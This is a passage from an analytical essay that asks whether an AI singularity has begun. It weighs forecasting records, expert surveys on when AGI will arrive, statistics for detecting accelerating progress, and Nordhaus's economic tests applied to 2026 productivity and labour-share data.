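The benchmark forecasts were good. Across the five benchmarks, the median ratio of actual to expected gains was 1.06, where 1 would be exact. The models gained 1.7 times as many points as people expected on Cybench and 0.8 times as many on SWE-bench Verified. Forecasts about the wider world were worse. People underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure, and they overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological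 and nuclear threats to "high", which it did.

The accuracy of the 2025 forecasts does not show that AI had become easier to predict since 2022. The forecasters were mostly volunteers who followed AI closely, half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, and they had a much shorter period to forecast. The benchmark results also cannot show whether human-level machines will arrive by 2030, because people who expected them later forecast the benchmarks about equally well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reader would infer from the results that the 2030 prediction is right.

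The evidence from 2026 more clearly suggests that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Within three weeks of the survey's start, the best figure had therefore risen by more than four-fifths of the amount experts had expected by December.

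### The Millennium problems

Mathematics provided an even bigger surprise. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median estimates as 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year later, and the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November 2026.

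Even so, the 10 percent forecast will probably be recorded as a success. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland explains in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave 2 percent for 2027 because of the waiting period. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. His 2027 forecast should earn an almost perfect score, even though AI did the mathematics in 2026. Anyone using forecasting records to detect a singularity would have to distinguish what AI did from what the rules allowed the judges to count.

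The result was also foreseeable. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI produced the solution about twenty months after he spoke. In June 2025, by contrast, the Clay Institute's president thought AI was still "very far away" from contributing anything serious on these problems. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis, while those who gave low ones mostly didn't mention him or dismissed such statements as corporate talk. This looks more like a gap between insiders and outsiders than a limit to prediction, since someone at the right company could see roughly what was coming, but an outsider can't easily tell which company promises to believe.

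People might also fall behind AI in foresight, if it could predict events that they could not. So far this has not happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters outscored AI programs in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, three of them by more than chance would explain. In 2026 the professionals still led every individual program on the site's leaderboard.

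### How long experts think it will take

The most widely quoted evidence about arrival dates is less solid than it sounds. Live Science's report on Altman and Musk cited a 2025 study of over 8,000 predictions, some of which gave a roughly 50 percent chance of human-level AGI within a few decades. The study is a regularly updated web page by Cem Dilmegani, principal analyst at the research firm AIMultiple. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* had covered the version of 18 February 2025, and the count stood at 8,590 in May of that year in Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*

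Dilmegani pooled existing surveys, forecasts from prediction sites and statements by well-known individuals. He had collected 10,000 predictions by the November 2026 version of his *AGI/Singularity*. More than 6,000 come from respondents to eleven surveys, and 3,900 come from the prediction sites Manifold, Kalshi and Metaculus. One survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023 supplies over a quarter of the total.

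The surveys' questions differed. Respondents to one in 2018 estimated when AI could do 99 percent of the tasks that people are paid for, and respondents to another in 2019 estimated when it would beat the median worker at 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. Dilmegani treats "singularity" as another name for AGI, so his dates are a poor guide to anything that comes after AGI. His overall answer is the late 2020s to early 2030s, although he notes that in most of the surveys, the date by which AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving falls between 2047 and 2061. Live Science's earlier article wrongly reported that the 2023 survey suggested AGI by 2040 at the latest, when Dilmegani's page gives only a 50 percent chance by 2047.

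Superintelligence gets less attention in these surveys. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 550 people about it. The experts among them thought the chance of AGI would pass 50 percent sometime between 2040 and 2050. They gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of AGI and a 75 percent chance that it would follow within thirty. Together, these answers make superintelligence likely by about 2080, but they predate every large language model. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected far slower progress than company leaders who warn that superintelligence is imminent.

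The panel's survey of April and May 2026, the newest of these, had answers from 205 experts. They included economists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, so the 2023 survey remains the most recent large survey of AI researchers alone. For this question, the 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

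The question is therefore about a future vote, and the panel might not agree until years after AGI arrived. The institute previously revised *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel, after readers objected that it presented predictions of panellists' future opinions as ordinary probabilities.

People who run AI companies give much earlier dates. In October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. Altman said during 2026 that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, but that the company was "not quite yet" there. If the singularity is a step beyond AGI, as Marcus assumes, that admission is hard to reconcile with his July claim.

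None of these dates can show that the singularity has not begun. The median of 2050 does show that most of the panel did not think AGI had arrived by May 2026, and the opinion of people who follow the field is some evidence. But few of them could see the AI companies' internal models, and they were predicting when AGI would exist, whereas Altman's claim was about the start of a process. Someone could consistently expect AGI in 2035 and believe that the process leading to it was already under way.

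A distant forecast is also weak evidence that an event isn't imminent. In November 2025, the median forecast of 61 Metaculus users was that the next Millennium problem would be solved in September 2031, according to a related question page by the user isinlor (2020). They gave a one-in-four chance of a solution before October 2028. OpenAI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, ten months after these forecasts.

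Changes in expert forecasts are more informative than the dates themselves. The 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers asked nearly identical questions, but the median date for human-level machines moved twelve years earlier, from 2059 to 2047. A single shift like this could be a reasonable response to ChatGPT. But if the dates keep moving closer, experts are systematically underestimating progress, because anyone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year should move it now.

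### Does every year look like the turning point?

Anil Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". Feeling that we are at a critical point is therefore not evidence that the singularity has begun.

For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2ⁿ after *n* years. A year earlier it was 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the last year added 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹, half the present level.

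| Year | Level | Added in the last year | To be added next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |

In either year 5 or year 20, someone could truthfully say that half of the present level had come in the past twelve months and that the next twelve would add as much as all of history. A graph wouldn't distinguish the two years either, because the recent years would look identical if each person scaled it so that the present level touched the top.

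The history of singularity claims fits this well. Axios announced the idea's return in 2023. In early February 2026, Musk called a site where AI agents talk to one another the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network...*). Five months later, he and Altman declared that it was here. Altman's 2025 essay describes the curve as Seth does, yet concludes that the takeoff has started. Seth's conclusion is better, because the curve would have looked the same from a point years earlier.

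Bostrom offered a different reason why people might not notice. In remarks to Business Insider quoted by The Week, he compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a person would "glide over the hole's event horizon" without noticing any change. His comparison is about a point of no return, so it could apply even if AI progress were slow. It also undermines Altman's use of the same image in 2025, because if nobody can feel the crossing, his impression of being past the event horizon isn't evidence that we are.

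But a traveller who measured the black hole's mass and their own position could calculate when they would cross the horizon. All dates on Seth's curve look alike only because the doubling time never changes. In an intelligence explosion the doubling time shrinks, and someone with good records could likewise detect that, although perhaps not very soon.

### Telling a faster trend from noise

In the fastest case of the feedback equation, AI ability takes 12 months to double, then 8.5, then 6, then 4.2, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Suppose each measured doubling time is typically wrong by about a third, because benchmarks are imperfect and companies release models at irregular intervals. After two doublings, an analyst might measure 12 months and then 8.5. The difference is smaller than the error, so the doubling time could easily be constant.

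With more doublings, the analyst can fit a trend and compare it with its standard error, which is roughly the size of trend that chance alone would produce. Analysts usually take a trend seriously only if it is at least about twice its standard error.

| Doublings measured | Trend ÷ standard error | Months elapsed | Months left of the 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 26.5 | 14.5 |
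| 4 | 2.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 33.7 | 7.2 |

Four measured doublings are enough to detect the change here, but by then three-quarters of the time has passed. So Seth is wrong that people could identify the change only afterwards, though in this example they would have only ten months' notice. Halving the error would allow detection at the third doubling and give about four more months' notice.

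*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a method that combines results from many models and benchmarks, which gives an analyst more data points. In simulations where the pace of AI progress suddenly doubled, the method detected the change within two to three months when noise was moderate. It also raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. If an analyst starts out thinking there is a one-in-five chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm would raise that chance to only about 40 percent, even if the method never missed a real doubling (0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 0.4). The researchers recommend treating alarms as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

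On real data, their method found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. The near miss shows how arbitrary such a threshold can be. They wrote their paper about a year and a half after the speed-up, so detecting a change quickly in simulations doesn't guarantee that people will establish it quickly in practice. A separate study of time horizons had found a similar change in 2024.

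The choice of baseline can also hide an acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends comparing progress with a fixed period, because analysts who keep updating the trend will include the acceleration in it and may never see a break. For example, if the pace rose by 20 percent every year, each year would look only slightly faster than the last, but after ten years the pace would be about six times the original.

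METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace uses a baseline that starts in March 2024, almost exactly when the earlier speed-up began. Multiplying that speed-up of 1.95 times by METR's 1.9 would make Anthropic's recent pace about 3.7 times that of the whole field before April 2024. Two doublings in a row would look more like an explosion than a single doubling would, but the two figures come from different scales and different sets of models. The first speed-up probably also came more from new training methods, such as those behind models that reason step by step, than from AI doing the research. A baseline starting in 2023 would at least let METR check whether Anthropic's own pace had risen twice.

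## Has the economy changed pace?

AI companies hold most of the records that could reveal an intelligence explosion early, but anyone can look at the economy. Marcus argued that if the singularity had arrived, employers who boasted that AI had let them cut staff would not be hiring again. He added that the world has not reached the age of abundance that Musk and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis insist AI will bring.

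### Cutting staff and hiring them back

Marcus calls the hiring reversals the "Klarna Effect", after the Swedish payments company. Klarna began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using a chatbot to cut costs, according to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026). The same Associated Press article reports that Ford said in June 2026 it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected. The *Wall Street Journal* report that Marcus relied on also mentions executives who want to bring back people they laid off.

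Nobody knows how common this is, because companies don't always announce that they have changed their minds. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies, about a third of the firms that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. The cuts also continue. By late June, US employers had attributed nearly 90,000 job cuts to AI in 2026, according to WPXI's *Companies that eliminated positions because of AI now looking to rehire employees* (2026). That is less than 0.1 percent of American jobs. Employers' stated reasons are also a poor guide to what AI can do because, as Bussewitz notes, some companies cut jobs to free up money to spend on AI.

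Broader employment figures are mixed. Programming is heavily exposed to AI, yet US software employment was at a record high in February 2026, according to a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* column in Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026). Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the financial services company Ramp. Over two years, the heaviest spenders on AI increased their staff by 10 percent, while the bottom two-thirds of adopters had no growth. A firm that is already growing has more money to spend on AI, so this result doesn't show that AI creates jobs. The same article mentions that US employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs in July, the month of Altman's remark, but one month's total doesn't show the cause.

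These figures support Marcus's view that AI has not replaced most workers. They are weaker evidence about the singularity, because a singularity might not put people out of work. In the most developed economic model of one, people can keep their jobs, and their wages rise faster than ever.

### When growth can run away

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, built that model. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asks whether improvements in computing could make the whole economy grow faster and faster. Cheap computing alone is not enough, because people cannot eat information, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace other goods and inputs.

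Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. Suppose computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. If firms respond by using 1.25 percent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 1.25, and their spending on computing rises by about 0.25 percent relative to pay. If they use only 0.5 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5, and computing's share of spending falls. So whether computing comes to dominate the economy or shrinks to a trivial part of it depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

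The share matters because it determines how much the economy gains from better computers. In Nordhaus's model, workers and information capital (computers and software) produce everything. If *α* is capital's share of income, then

growth of output = *α* × (growth in capital's quality + growth in its quantity) + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Suppose the number of workers is constant and the quality and quantity of information capital together grow by 15 percent a year. Output grows by 4.5 percent a year if capital's share is 30 percent, and by 12 percent if it is 80 percent. With the higher share, the economy has more output to invest in computers, so their quantity also grows faster, which raises growth again.

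If the elasticity is below 1, the share falls towards zero and better computers eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, the share rises towards 100 percent and the growth rate increases without limit. Output is still finite at every date, so this runaway is milder than the fastest case of the feedback equation for AI research.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve by 10 percent a year. Little seemed to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth went off the top of his chart. By year 80 wages were growing by 200 percent a year, although workers received a vanishing share of income. He also considered an economy with skilled and unskilled workers. If computers can fully replace unskilled workers, those workers lose their jobs or nearly all their pay, while skilled workers remain fully employed.

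In this model, a company could be rehiring during a singularity, which weakens Marcus's first argument. His second argument is stronger, because the model predicts abundance. An economy growing 20 percent a year, the rate Nordhaus uses to define a singularity, doubles in less than four years.

Robin Hanson, another economist, pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model has no AI that designs better AI, so its route to a singularity differs from I. J. Good's, and passing its tests would not show that AI was improving itself. If AI research did speed up, computers would improve by more than 10 percent a year and the singularity would come sooner.

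### Seven signs

Nordhaus derived seven signs of a singularity, six from production and one from what households buy. The table gives his results for the United States.

| What he measured | What a singularity would look like | What he found | Sign present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | Products whose prices fall fastest take a growing share | Shifts in spending reduced growth slightly, by at most 0.1 points a year | No |
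| Productivity, as output from a given amount of labour and capital | Growth speeds up | Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | No |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falls ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | No |
| Capital relative to output, adjusted for quality | Rises rapidly | Fell 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | No |
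| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising, but from a very low level | Yes |
| Real wages | Grow ever faster | Grew 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | No |

In the simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 percent. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 and estimated that the US would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He concluded that the singularity was not near, and intended his tests to be ones that others could keep updating. A later version of the paper, published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021, reached the same conclusion. Its introduction, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), describes the tests as possible early warning signs.

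The information test is the less convincing of the two positive results. Computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5 to 3.7 percent of private capital between 1990 and 2012, while software rose from 0.7 to 1.6 percent. Their combined share barely changed, from 5.2 to 5.3 percent. The test is clearly positive for that period only if research and development also counts as information capital.

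Nordhaus thought these two tests were perhaps the most useful, because they compare sums of money and mostly avoid the problem of adjusting prices for quality. But he calculated capital's share as everything other than pay and benefits, which includes depreciation, mineral royalties and some income that self-employed people earn from their own work. It can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to computers.

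### The tests in 2026

Productivity growth, one of the most important tests, has barely moved in the predicted direction. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The first estimate for the previous year was 1.9 percent, according to The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years*. In March the Bureau put average growth over the current business cycle at 2.2 percent a year, so the latest figure is about average.

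Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure, but the 3.6 percent is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, meaning the growth a full year would bring if every quarter were as good. The 2.1 percent figure implies that the previous three quarters averaged only about 1.6 percent. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of just 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated that productivity grew by 2.7 percent a year between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, well above trend. Growth has since slowed, but Nordhaus's model requires it to keep rising.

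These figures measure output per hour, while Nordhaus charted a measure that also accounts for how much capital workers use. Output per hour can rise simply because firms buy more equipment, so heavy spending on AI should have made an acceleration easier to see. But the estimates are provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and later raised it to 5.2.

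Capital's share of income has moved much further. Labour's share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share going to everything other than labour has therefore risen 11 percentage points in 26 years, to 47.2 percent. How soon it will reach Nordhaus's 80 percent depends on the period used to set the trend.

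| Trend since | Rise in the non-labour share | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960 (workers' share at its highest) | 0.2 points a year | About 2190 |
| Early 2000 | 0.4 points a year | About 2100 |
| Early 2026 | 0.9 points in one quarter, or 3.6 a year | About 2035 |

The middle row gives the same date that Nordhaus found in 2015. Capital's share has risen, as his model predicts, but over the whole period since 2000 it has risen no faster than he expected. The last row is weak evidence because it uses only one quarter. Crosby reports that corporate profits rose by 9 percent in that quarter, and they can fall just as quickly. Still, Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that workers' share had mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Its fall below that range is worth watching.

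By a second official measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The percentage is lower because this measure covers the whole economy and defines income differently. *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low* (Prior, 2026) describes this as the first time since 1929 that workers have received less than half, so an economy without computers could evidently produce a similar share.

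Wages show little sign of the rapid growth in Nordhaus's simulation. Newsroom America reports that labour costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent in the third quarter. Given the 3.6 percent rise in productivity, this means hourly pay rose at a rate of about 2.9 percent before inflation, and less in real terms.

The boom in AI chips has probably raised information capital's share of all capital, but chip sales don't show by how much. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.5-fold annual growth measures computing power, while Nordhaus's test measures value. If computing power grows 2.5-fold while its price halves, spending on chips rises by only a quarter. Information capital also started from a low share. To grow from 5 percent of the total to 80 percent, its value relative to other capital would have to double about six times. That would take 30 years at five years per doubling, or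 12 years at two.

Capital's share of income has risen while productivity growth has so far stayed ordinary, which is hard to explain with Nordhaus's model alone. If computers were replacing enough labour to start runaway growth, output should be growing faster too. Phillips links the rising capital share to workers' weaker bargaining position over the past five years. That explanation doesn't require a singularity, though AI could be one reason workers' position has weakened.

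### Change that takes time

The main reply is that changes in the economy will lag behind progress in the laboratories. Axios argues that even if an intelligence explosion happened quickly inside the AI companies, it could take far longer to transform daily life. Companies would have to redesign how they work, governments would need to develop expertise, and workers would have to decide when to trust systems that change faster than anyone can evaluate them.

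The rehiring stories show where some of this time goes. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that employees do a lot of work that isn't in any job description, such as building trust within a team. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, said organisations spend too little time working out where people add value. A company has to identify such work and write it down before it can hand it to a model, and a better model only partly removes that need. In November Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, but those projects came with a brief describing the work, and the finished product was a file.

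The delay argument is sound but limited. Altman spoke in July 2026, and the newest productivity figures run to September, so we shouldn't expect them to show an intelligence explosion even if one began on the day of the podcast. Nordhaus's simulation also supports the argument, because growth in it looks unremarkable for decades before it accelerates. In an online discussion of his paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant agreed that the tests were evidence against an early singularity but still gave it a meaningful probability, and later added that Nordhaus had relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data.

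### Richer with a smaller GDP

Altman has questioned whether the usual statistics would ever show the change. According to Sanders, Altman called AI "massively deflationary" in December and said GDP might fall while people's quality of life rose a lot.

Whether he is right depends on which GDP he means. Suppose people buy 100 songs at $1 each, then AI cuts the price to 5 cents and they buy 1,000. Spending falls from $100 to $50, so GDP in current dollars goes down. But real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and real output of songs has risen tenfold, so falling prices alone don't hide growth. Nordhaus's tests use real output to measure productivity, so a boom with falling prices should show up in them.

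Altman has a better case where a price falls to zero. GDP values goods at what people pay, so a free medical adviser would add nothing to GDP and might reduce it by replacing paid appointments. Statisticians can also miss improvements in quality. People in Silicon Valley made the same complaint about smartphones a decade ago, when Google's chief economist Hal Varian argued that official figures overlooked an explosion of productivity.

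Nordhaus tried to measure the omission. Businesses bought 77 percent of information technology in 2002, and any efficiency they gained from it should appear in their own output. He then valued the time people spent online for pleasure, and estimated that leaving it out had lowered measured growth by 0.04 percentage points a year. His stated assumptions imply about three times that, but even 0.12 points would be too little to hide a singularity. Free AI could be worth far more to people than free websites were, so a new estimate might be larger. It would have to be about 18 points to bring 2026's growth from 2.1 percent to around 20.

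Some of what Altman promises can also be measured without prices. He expects AI to end the common cold, and doctors could count cases. Researchers could also measure how long people live and how many hours they work for a given standard of living. With these measures, a flaw in GDP would not count against his claim, but evidence could still show that it was wrong.

### Putting a limit on the delay

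If someone accepts any length of delay between an intelligence explosion and its economic effects, no economic result can count against their claim that one has begun. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion began in 2026, and a 50 percent chance that, if it did, national statistics would show it by the end of 2031. If the statistics still look ordinary then, their estimate that it began in 2026 should fall from 50 percent to 33 percent. If they expect a longer delay and think there is only a 10 percent chance that the effects would be visible by then, their estimate should fall only to 47 percent. People who make the delay argument should say how long they expect the delay to be, which neither Axios nor Altman does.

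Nordhaus's threshold of 20 percent growth is too high to give early warning, because an economy growing that fast would already have changed radically. A more useful threshold is productivity growth of about 4.4 percent a year, double the current cycle's rate. A single year at that rate could be chance, so the test should use an average over several years. If growth in a single year typically differs from the trend by 1.5 percentage points, a three-year average typically differs by about 0.9. A rise of 2.2 points would be two and a half times that, so three years at 4.4 percent would be hard to dismiss as luck.

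Capital's share of income could provide a second check. If the non-labour share keeps rising at its average pace since 2000, it will be about 49.5 percent at the end of 2031. If it passes 55 percent by then, it will have risen more than three times as fast as that. Neither this nor the productivity result would be enough alone, because a productivity boom can come from an ordinary technology and profits can rise at workers' expense. Both together by 2031 would be good evidence that the economy had changed pace in the way Nordhaus described. Growth would have to keep rising afterwards to be evidence of a runaway rather than a single step up.

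Some industries should respond sooner. A client who pays a freelancer for an animation can use AI for the next job without redesigning a company, and call centres already keep scripts and records of their work. If AI is as capable as Altman suggests, prices and employment in these industries should change sharply by the end of 2028. If call centres employ nearly as many people then as in 2026, that would be strong evidence that AI's abilities, or people's willingness to rely on them, are still far short of a singularity.
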